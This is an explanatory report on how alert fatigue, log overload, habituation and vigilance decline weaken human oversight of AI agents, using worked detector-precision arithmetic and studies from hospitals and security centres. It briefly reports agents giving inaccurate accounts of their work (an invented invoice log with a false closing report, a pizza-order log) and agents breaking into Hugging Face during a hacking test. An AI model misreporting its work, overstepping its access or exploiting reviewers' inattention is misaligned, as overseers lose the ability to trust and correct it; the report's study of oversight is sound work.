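# Alert fatigue and log overload in human oversight of AI agents, and the displays meant to relieve them

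## The reviewer's task and the arithmetic of log volume

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as any mechanism by which people monitor or validate an automated system, intervene in its work or override it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. The person who checks the agent's work is the reviewer, who in a control room is called an operator.

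Reviewers work from logs, alerts and approval prompts. A log records an agent's actions, tool results and stated reasons in order. An alert is a signal that the reviewer should look at something (hospitals and control rooms call it an alarm). An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse the agent's next action before it runs.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, in which 74% of the systems relied primarily on human evaluation. The study also found that 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, which keeps each stretch of log short. Longer runs, and many agents running at once, produce more log entries than any reviewer can read carefully.

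### A log with one fault in it

Some papers call a log a trace or a trajectory. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists the contents of a software-writing agent's log as tool calls with their arguments, the results, and commentary in ordinary language between them. In the invented log below, a small firm has asked an agent to email a reminder to every customer whose invoice is more than 30 days overdue.

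| No. | Time | Action | Result | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Read the file of open invoices | 412 rows | "I need the full list first." |
| 2 | 09:14:06 | Select invoices more than 30 days overdue | 23 rows | "These customers need a reminder." |
| 3 | 09:14:11 | Look up 23 addresses in the customer list | 22 found; none for Hartley & Sons | "One address is missing." |
| 4 | 09:14:16 | Search old correspondence for "Hartley" | 2 matches: Hartley Ltd; Hartley & Sons | "Using the first match." |
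| 5 | 09:14:22 | Fill in the reminder template | 23 drafts | "Each draft has the amount and the due date." |
| 6 | 09:14:28 | Send 23 emails | 23 accepted | "All drafts are complete." |
| 7 | 09:14:33 | Write a closing report | Saved | "Reminders sent to all 23 overdue customers." |

The fault is in entry 4. The agent took the address of Hartley Ltd, an unrelated firm, which now knows what Hartley & Sons owes. No tool returned an error. A reviewer who read entry 4 alone could easily miss the fault, because only entry 3 shows which Hartley the agent was looking for. The agent acted on the mistake in entry 6, and entry 7 contains a false statement, but counting the fault only where it began gives one faulty entry in seven.

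Even a careful reader of a log can be misled, because the log may not match what happened. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an interface for overseeing an agent that operates a web browser. One participant had the agent order a pizza and believed the log when it listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held two.

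### Approval, watching and reading afterwards

A reviewer can step in before an action, during the run or after it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four forms of oversight work. Two of them, configuring the agent and planning the task with it, happen before there is any log to read. The others are monitoring in real time and reviewing afterward. Approval prompts add another point of control. Magentic-UI supports review before, during and after in one window by asking for approval before irreversible actions, showing the browser live, and keeping the log with a summary of the answer.

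Approval is the only kind of review that guarantees the agent waits. In the invoice log, the prompt would come just before entry 6, because nobody can recall a sent email. It would read something like "Send 23 emails?", which would look reasonable to the reviewer because the wrong address appears two entries earlier. To refuse for the right reason, the reviewer would have to open the log or check the recipients one by one, at every such prompt, while the agent waits. Instead, users tend to approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent going and stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

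Watching lets the reviewer interrupt at any point, provided they notice in time. The invoice task took 31 seconds, and entry 4 was the newest line for six seconds. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents in general produce intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them. Agents can also be too slow to watch. Magentic-UI took so long over its tasks that eight of the twelve participants wanted to do something else while it ran and come back later.

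Reading the log afterwards removes the time pressure. The reviewer can compare entry 3 with entry 4 and see the problem, but Hartley Ltd already has the email, so the reviewer can only repair the damage and learn from it for the next run. This kind of reading was also hard work. Nine of the twelve participants complained that text, screenshots and plans were wordy, repetitive or unclear, and one said it was difficult to go back after missing the moment.

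The outcomes in that study were poor even though a person oversaw every run. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted wrong results in one of nine attempts at the pizza order, five of ten at a collection of recipes, and ten of twelve at a comparison of aquarium ticket prices. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these shares don't show how often such agents fail in ordinary use. They do show that errors can get past a person who has approval prompts, a live view and a full log.

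### Alert fatigue and log overload

Alert fatigue is a decline in a person's attention and response to alerts after exposure to many of them, whatever the cause. Log overload occurs when reading the log properly would take more time than the reviewers have. Because overload depends only on the time needed and the time available, it can exist before anyone has read any of the log.

Suppose an agent sends its reviewer 40 approval prompts a day, and each takes 15 seconds to read properly, for a total of ten minutes. After two months in which every prompt has been harmless, the reviewer clicks "allow" without reading. This is alert fatigue without overload, because the reviewer had enough time to read every prompt.

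A rested, keen reviewer on the first morning of a new job might have 10,000 log entries to read by evening and no alerts. Most of the entries would still be unread at the end of the day. The reviewer would be severely overloaded without having alert fatigue.

The two problems need different remedies. More reviewers would relieve the overload, since each would have a smaller share of the log. They would do much less for the reviewer with the 40 prompts, because two people splitting those prompts would each still see one harmless request after another. Cutting the prompts to the two or three that need a decision would help that reviewer but would not shorten the second reviewer's log. Many workplaces will have both problems, and they look alike from outside because in both cases nobody examined an entry that went by.

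Dhanorkar and colleagues found that the developers they studied settle for efficient rather than perfect oversight. One habit was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. Such a shortcut could come from fatigue, overload or a sensible judgement about where the risk lies, and the shortcut alone is not enough to tell which. The developers were also experienced users in well-resourced organisations, and 12 of the 17 worked at the same large company as the researchers.

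### Catch rate, false alarms, base rate and precision

The catch rate is the share of real faults that a reviewer or detector finds. Measuring it requires knowing how many faults there were, and reviewers' own impressions are a weak substitute for that count. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a controlled study in which 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose output was correct, visibly broken or silently defective. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

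Most proposals for relieving reviewers put a detector, software that flags suspicious entries, between the log and the reviewer. A false alarm is an alert where nothing is wrong. Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real fault. The base rate is the share of all log entries that contain a real fault, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

Take a firm whose agents write 10,000 log entries a day, of which 10 are faulty. The base rate is 0.1%. A detector catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 1% of the sound entries. Both figures sound respectable. One day's results look like this:

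| | Faulty entries | Sound entries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| No alert | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detector finds 9 of the 10 faults and also flags 1% of the 9,990 sound entries, or about 100. Of the roughly 109 alerts, 9 are real, a precision of about 8%, so a reviewer will find nothing wrong in about eleven of every twelve alerts.

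The general formula follows from the same steps. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the share of sound entries that the detector flags. Then

precision = (*c* × *b*) / (*c* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With *b* = 0.001, *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01, the top line is 0.0009 and the bottom line 0.01089, which gives 0.083.

In one day, the detector flags 1% of the 9,990 sound entries, and 92% of its 109 alerts are false. These two percentages are easy to confuse. A vendor will naturally quote the 1% figure, but the 92% figure describes the alerts the reviewer has to check.

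The formula also shows that when faults are rare, nearly all the gain in precision comes from reducing false alarms. A perfect catch rate would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, because the hundred false alarms would remain. If the detector instead flagged 0.1% of sound entries, a tenth of the original rate, it would raise about 10 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones, and precision would rise to 47%.

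When agents improve but the detector stays the same, a larger share of the alarms the reviewer sees are false. If only one entry in 10,000 is faulty, the detector still raises about 100 false alarms a day but catches less than one real fault a day on average, so its precision falls below 1%. At 100 faults a day, the same detector's precision would be 48%. Precision measured on one system, or on a test set filled with faults, therefore does not carry over to a system with a different base rate.

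The detector is still useful. A reviewer who opened 109 entries at random would find a fault about one day in nine, whereas the 109 flagged entries contain nine faults every day, a rate roughly 80 times that of the log as a whole. But about eleven of every twelve alerts are false alarms, so reviewers learn to expect nothing from the next one. The tenth fault is among the 9,891 entries without an alert, which a reviewer who trusts the detector has no reason to check.

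### Reading time against reviewer hours

The time needed to read a day's log is the number of entries times the average reading time per entry. The time available is the number of reviewers times the hours each can spend reading that day. If the time needed exceeds the time available, the reviewers are overloaded and part of the log stays unread, however diligent they are.

At 20 seconds an entry, 10,000 entries take 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours. A reviewer who reads for six hours a day gets through 1,080 entries, so the firm would need ten reviewers to read everything. One reviewer can read about 11% of the log. If faults are scattered at random, even a reviewer who spots every fault in the entries they read will catch, on average, only about 11% of all faults.

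The detector removes 99% of the log, and reading the remaining 109 flagged entries at 20 seconds each takes 36 minutes. But deciding whether an alert is real usually takes more than reading one line. For entry 4 in the invoice log, it would mean going back to entry 3 and perhaps opening the correspondence. At five minutes per alert, checking all 109 would take about nine hours, which is again more time than one reviewer has.

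The 20 seconds is an assumption, and there is little evidence to test it against. *AgentGUI* (2026) offers a rough check. Eight participants answered questions about agent logs with both a new interface and an existing viewer, Hermes Dashboard. The new interface saved 59 seconds per question when people had to work out how the agent had spent its time, and 74 seconds when they had to identify the files and other output it had produced. The second kind of question must therefore have taken more than 74 seconds in Hermes Dashboard. This figure cannot be converted into seconds per entry, because answering a question can mean searching a whole log. But it suggests that 20 seconds is quick for any entry that a reviewer must understand in context.

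It is also hard to guess from an agent's accuracy how much of its work needs review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison, from a work called READY, of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. If these rates are shares of cases, the first system needed 960 more reviews per 10,000 cases.

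In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted more than 70,000 messages and files that roughly 1,200 agents had posted to a shared message board. A single reviewer who spent 20 seconds on each of 70,000 items would need about 389 hours, or 65 working days at six hours a day.

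The agents posted all of it between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, on average about one item every six seconds. Keeping up with the posts as they appeared would have taken three people reading around the clock. The investigation had three people on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Even at twelve hours a day each, that comes to 216 hours, and the message board was only one of their two main sources. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run. METR describes these transcripts as extremely long.

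METR therefore gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits during the investigation. Few reviewers have that budget or a log of that size, but an ordinary firm can calculate its log volume with the same multiplication.

### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

The EU AI Act will make some of this work a legal duty. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor its operation, and detect and address anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system safely.

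The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. For remote biometric identification, the Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

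These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them, in part because the technical standards for providers were late, as European Parliament Research explains in *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026). Under *Article 113*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent that sends invoice reminders would probably fall outside both groups.

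Article 14 requires oversight measures proportionate to a system's risk, autonomy and context of use. It sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on how much log one reviewer can be assigned. A provider could supply a complete log, a live view and a stop button, and the deployer could still leave one person with 56 hours of reading a day.

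## How false alarms lead people to ignore true ones

Reviewers who have come to expect false alarms respond to true alerts late or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

The effect begins with ordinary learning. Suppose a new reviewer has no idea how reliable the detector is. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next alert is real as (*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of alerts opened so far and *r* is the number that were real. The estimate starts at one half. If every alert is false, it falls to a third after one alert, a seventh after five and a thirteenth, or about 8%, after eleven. That matches the detector's true precision in the 10,000-entry example, so the reviewer's low expectations are correct at that point.

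Bad luck can make a reviewer underestimate how often alerts are real. With that detector, about one reviewer in 13 would find that the first 30 alerts were all false, and would then put the chance that the next one is real at 3%. Only real alerts can correct the estimate, and a reviewer who has stopped opening alerts no longer finds out which ones were real.

Even very sensitive detectors often have low precision, meaning that a large share of their alarms are false, as Getty, Swets and colleagues point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995). A more sensitive detector may therefore not stop people from ignoring true alarms.

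### Matching responses to reliability

People seem to respond to an alarm more or less often depending on how often it is right. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of subjects answered a share of alarms close to the share they expected to be true. If they expected a quarter of the alarms to be true, they answered about a quarter. Psychologists call this probability matching. The other 10% or so answered all of the alarms or none.

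Matching is a poor strategy when the alerts look alike. In the 10,000-entry example, 9 of the day's 109 alerts are real. A reviewer who matched would open about 9 alerts at random and find an average of 0.7 real faults a day. The detector catches 90% of real faults, but the detector and this reviewer together would catch only about 7%. Real reviewers would probably do better because they have clues and can open the alerts that look worst.

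Probability matching also appears in experiments without alarms. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe a general tendency to spread choices across options even when this lowers the total reward. They cite research suggesting that the tendency is instinctive and that people may be able to overrule it.

### Acting on an alert and relaxing without one

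An alerting system also affects what people do when there is no alert. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, distinguishes compliance, the tendency to act when an alert calls for action, from reliance, the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. A reviewer who opens every alert and never looks at an unflagged entry is high on both.

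Compliance should depend on the detector's precision, which is 8% in the example, while reliance should depend on the share of unflagged entries that are sound, which is 9,890 out of 9,891. A reviewer could therefore doubt every alert from this detector and still have good reason to trust that an unflagged entry is sound.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether people treat compliance and reliance separately. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to follow a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to work out the gauge's value and press a key when it left a safe range. One group had no help. The others had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure, and the researchers told them whether it was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Each student did 80 scored trials, half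 of them with a failure.

| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Average response time | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

The detection score is *d′*, a standard measure of how well someone tells failures from normal readings, where zero means guessing. The aid that gave false alarms announced every failure, but the students who used it were slower and less accurate than those with no aid, and it did more harm than an aid that missed 32 of 40 failures.

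False alarms lowered compliance, as expected. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert from the false-alarm-prone aid, against 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid, but they still agreed with 93% of the true alerts. Dixon and colleagues think the students were checking the gauge before they pressed the key.

False alarms also lowered reliance, even though this aid never missed a failure and the students could have ignored the gauge while it was silent. In the seconds before any alert or failure, these students made larger joystick errors in following the target than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they were still looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms lead people to conclude that the whole aid is bad because they notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss. Another possible explanation they give is that the extra alerts were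 distracting.

Misses lowered reliance and had no measurable effect on compliance. Whether false alarms are worse than misses overall depends on the task. They were clearly worse for the gauge, but the difference in joystick error between the two faulty aids was not statistically significant. Each group had only about eight students.

The result may not carry over to logs, where misses could easily do more damage than false alarms. Students with the miss-prone aid could make up for its misses by watching one gauge, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. A log reviewer would have to read 9,891 unflagged entries to do the same. The screen also flashed green or red after each trial to show students whether they had been right, whereas a reviewer may never learn about a missed fault.

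### When an alert is worth opening

Some ignored alerts deserve to be ignored. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss that the reviewer prevents by opening it, and *C* the cost of looking. Opening the alert saves *p* × *L* on average, so it is worth opening when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose an investigation takes 5 minutes and the firm loses 10 hours of work, or 600 minutes, to each missed fault. An alert is then worth opening if the chance that it is real exceeds 5/600, or one in 120. At 8% precision, the chance is about ten times that. Opening an alert takes 5 minutes and saves about 50 on average, so all 109 alerts are worth opening.

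Only one of the 9,891 unflagged entries is faulty, so reading an unflagged entry saves 3.6 seconds on average but takes 20. Given these figures, the reviewer is right to skip entries the detector doesn't flag.

Checking all 109 alerts takes about nine hours, though, and a reviewer with six hours can check only 72. The other 37 contain about three real faults, and the firm will lose about 30 hours of work to them. The reviewer is not wrong to leave them, because checking one of the 37 would mean skipping one of the 72 and missing any fault it contained. The firm has less excuse, since about three more hours of review each day would prevent that loss.

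By contrast, a reviewer who matches probabilities, responding to alerts only as often as they prove true, opens nine in 45 minutes and leaves the other hundred closed with more than five hours left in the day. Each of those hundred was worth opening, and there was time to open most of them. Unless the reviewer spent that time on something more valuable, leaving them closed was a lapse.

The same test applies to approval prompts. The reviewer who got 40 prompts a day needed 15 seconds to read each one. If a harmful action would again waste 10 hours, reading the prompts is worthwhile as long as more than one in 2,400 is harmful. Two months of work brings about 1,700 prompts. If one prompt in 2,400 were harmful, there would still be about an even chance that all 1,700 were harmless. Two months without a harmful prompt is therefore too little evidence to justify clicking "allow" without reading.

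Small changes to the numbers can change whether an alert is worth opening. If only one entry in 10,000 were faulty, the same detector's precision would fall to 0.9%, and opening an alert would take 5 minutes and save 5.4 on average. If the loss were 9 hours instead of 10, opening it would no longer be worthwhile. If a reviewer recognises only half of the real faults they look at, an alert must be twice as likely to be real to justify opening it. *L* includes only the loss that can still be prevented, so for the invoice agent, an alert after the emails have gone out is worth much less than one before.

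Reviewers rarely know *p* or *L*, and they usually don't bear the loss themselves. The rule still helps in judging workplace evidence, because the share of alerts people dismiss means little without some idea of how many were worth answering.

### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units at the University of California, San Francisco, for 31 days. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent text messages. Of these, 381,560 sounded, which was 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes at each bed.

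Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six types against the recorded signals and judged 88.8% of them false. The rate varied widely by type. It was 32% for ventricular fibrillation and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm. One patient with weak electrical signals produced 45% of the alarms judged, so the overall rate depends a good deal on which patients were in the units that month.

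Many true alarms needed no action either. The nurse scientists confirmed that 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, were true, but 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

Excluding that patient's 334, there was about one treatable emergency for every 290 ventricular tachycardia alarms. At one minute per check, finding each emergency would take a nurse about five hours. That is worth doing when a life is at stake, but answering every audible alarm at the same rate would take more than three hours per bed per day, and nurses have other work. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that reacting to alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time.

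Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not record how staff responded, so their study cannot show whether nurses wrongly ignored any. They describe a 2010 death at another hospital, where a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The alarms were real and a life was at stake, so under the response rule someone should have checked on the patient. But if the staff did not hear the alarms, they never decided whether to respond.

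Researchers don't know how much each additional alarm adds to fatigue. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that they generally accept a link between alarms and fatigue but lack evidence on its size and don't agree on how to measure alarm fatigue. It also notes that manufacturers deliberately set alarms to go off easily. Manufacturers have good reason to fear a missed emergency, and the resulting false alarms take up nurses' time rather than their own.

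### Reminders and drug alerts

Hospital software gives better evidence of how people respond to alerts, because it records what clinicians do with each one. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The software had shown them about 1.27 million reminders, such as those about vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, while clinicians as a whole accepted fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

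Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, and each extra reminder was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of acceptance after adjustment for other differences. About a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year, and each five-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of acceptance. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits, which suggests that these clinicians were not dismissing reminders simply because they were busy.

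It's hard to say how many of these dismissals were mistakes. There were more than a million alerts, too many for the researchers to review by hand, and they say that many overrides are known to be appropriate. A doctor whose patient has already declined a vaccine learns little from the same reminder at the next visit. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats. They may have made a settled decision or fallen into a habit of not reading the reminders, and the records would look the same either way. The study was also observational, so patients whose records trigger many reminders may differ from other patients in ways that make the reminders less useful.

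Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review in which experts picked out the drug-interaction warnings that clinicians had been wrong to override. The only factor associated with these errors was the number of noncritical alerts that appeared at the same time, as the cry-wolf effect would predict. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden.

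*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, reports that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. The range dates from 2006 or earlier, since Ancker and colleagues take the same figures from a review published that year. The recent review also describes a medical centre whose software showed 48 alerts per admission. A later check found that 92% of them were clinically insignificant, which leaves 8% worth attention, the same share as in the 10,000-entry example. If clinicians there had overridden 92% of the alerts, the rate would be the same whether they had dismissed only the insignificant ones or had dismissed all eight in every 100 that mattered.

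Overriding an alert does not necessarily mean ignoring it. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. Their most common reason, given for 33% of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. For another 27%, they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If those reasons are true, the physicians followed the advice in about 60% of overrides, though some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

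Some alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists one meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also fired when an outpatient clinician opened the record, so outpatient clinicians were always right to override it.

Clinicians do accept alerts in some settings. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts warning that a patient's genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Emergency staff overrode 4% of theirs, while rheumatologists overrode 57% of the same kind of alert. The rheumatologists may have known more about these drugs or grown more tired of the warnings, but the acceptance rates alone don't show which.

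### Security analysts

Reviewing agent logs is most like the work of a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. In both jobs, people read alerts that software generates from logs, and real problems are very rare.

Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre in Illinois between 2018 and 2022. The nine-member security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were connected to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, in which the software correctly detects what its rule describes but the activity is legitimate.

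Nobody could have investigated all of these alerts, since even the 24,000 on a quiet day would take 2,000 hours at five minutes each. It would not have been worthwhile either, because if only 0.01% of alerts are true, each true one must prevent a loss of more than 833 hours to justify spending five minutes on every alert. That figure treats the alerts as separate, but in one attack a single compromised server set off 1,069 alerts of the same type, and an analyst who opened any one of them might have discovered the rest. From 2020 the centre also had software that automatically blocked some of the suspicious addresses.

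Ignoring most alerts was therefore reasonable at this centre, but the alerts also missed some attacks. Of the 11 successful attacks in the period, Yang and colleagues found four that analysts could not have detected without other sources, even if they had opened every network alert.

False alarms are difficult to remove at the source because harmless activity can set off the same rules as an attack. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is based on interviews with 21 security practitioners, and the figure in the title is one practitioner's estimate. Another had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes data, and attackers use it, so the customer's software raised an alarm at every sale. The team could not switch the rule off because it might also catch a real attack.

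Analysts can often tell true alarms from false ones when they examine them. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 employees of a security centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. Their decisions were correct 83% of the time, though they could rarely justify them correctly. However, they knew that researchers were watching, and they had a small set of alarms to judge instead of a day's worth.

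Ignoring an alarm was clearly wrong in the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a $1.6 million detection tool found the attackers' software and raised an alarm. Target's security team in Bangalore noticed it and passed it on to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. An alarm that analysts have already chosen to escalate is much more likely to be real than an ordinary alert from the same tool, and the possible loss was enormous compared with the effort of investigating. The tool could also have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

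## How repetition and rare faults weaken attention

People can stop examining what a system shows them even without false alarms. Attention also weakens when prompts look alike (habituation), when a watch is long (the vigilance decrement), when faults are rare (the low-prevalence effect) and when the automation has worked well for a long time (complacency). Someone who approves an agent's actions usually faces all four conditions at once, so the experiments that separate their effects come mostly from other kinds of work.

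### Habituation to repeated dialogs

Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that the brain forms a model of a warning when people first see it. The brain automatically compares later warnings with that model, and if they match, people rely on the model and look less closely at the warning itself. A warning that doesn't match regains their attention. The model also weakens if people don't see the warning for a day, though it is unlikely to fade completely in that time.

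Unlike the cry-wolf effect, habituation does not depend on what people believe about the alerts. A prompt that always looks the same becomes easier to overlook, even if it appears for good reason every time.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* that activity in the brain's visual-processing centres dropped sharply at the second exposure to a warning and kept falling with further exposures. To test whether a night's rest reverses this drop, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues, in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, scanned 15 people once a day for five days while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Twenty unchanging warnings appeared four times a day. Attention to them recovered somewhat overnight but still fell a great deal over the week. Another 20 warnings varied in appearance, with a symbol,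 a red background or some movement, and held attention much better.

People seem to habituate to important messages much as they do to unimportant ones. Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) found that several brain regions responded more strongly to warnings than to neutral images, but repetition reduced the response to both by a similar amount. Activity also rose in a network linked to mind wandering.

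To see what people would click, which brain scans cannot show, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. Four permissions were off limits, including deleting the user's photos and recording from the microphone at any time. The students passed a quiz on these four and were told they could lose their course credit for reviewing too many apps that requested them.

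At the start of the study, students refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing in appearance refused 76%. Refusals fell even though warnings were infrequent and faults were common. The 102 students included in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and 37% of the warnings listed a forbidden permission.

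Some of the decline probably had another cause. The researchers had checked that the apps were safe, so students who installed a forbidden one saw no harm and may have concluded that the rule didn't matter. Both groups had that experience, so the 21-point gap between them at the end is better evidence of habituation than the full 32-point fall in the group with unchanging warnings.

People can also bring the habit from other software. In Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010), 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. The more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it without reading, probably because they had already clicked through many such agreements. Users could do the same with a new agent's approval prompt from the first day if it looks like every other box with an "allow" button.

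Habituation is a particular problem for approval prompts because the frame stays the same while the content changes. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession before its text changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. In the invoice log from the first section, "Send 23 emails?" would look just like the last harmless request with the same wording.

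### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, radar observers on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter about tank crews, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

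Mackworth had people watch a clock-like hand that moved in regular steps and report whenever it took a double step. Double steps came about 12 times per half-hour, according to Gizmodo, or roughly once in 150 steps if the hand moved every second. Detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments found the same pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

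Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the source of the *d′* score in the gauge experiment, offers two possibilities. Watchers may lose sensitivity, meaning they become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal, or they may adopt a stricter criterion, meaning they need stronger evidence before reporting a signal. A stricter criterion reduces both correct reports and false alarms. A watcher who has stopped looking also produces fewer of both, so lapses are hard to distinguish from the other two.

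Two studies from 1963 reached opposite conclusions about why people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. One attributed the decline to lower sensitivity (the ability to tell signals from noise), the other to a stricter criterion (how much evidence a person needs before reporting a signal). *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, follows the dispute to the present. The two explanations are hard to separate, partly because people in these experiments make very few false alarms to begin with. A stricter criterion should reduce false alarms, but when there are almost none to reduce, it looks like a loss of sensitivity.

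Thomson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional words for animals without four legs, which were easy to report by mistake. When the researchers compared only the responses to these two kinds of word, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older evidence. When researchers applied a later method, which estimates lapses separately, to one large data set, they found evidence of lapses rather than a loss of sensitivity. The review concludes that several explanations are partly true and that their importance depends on the task.

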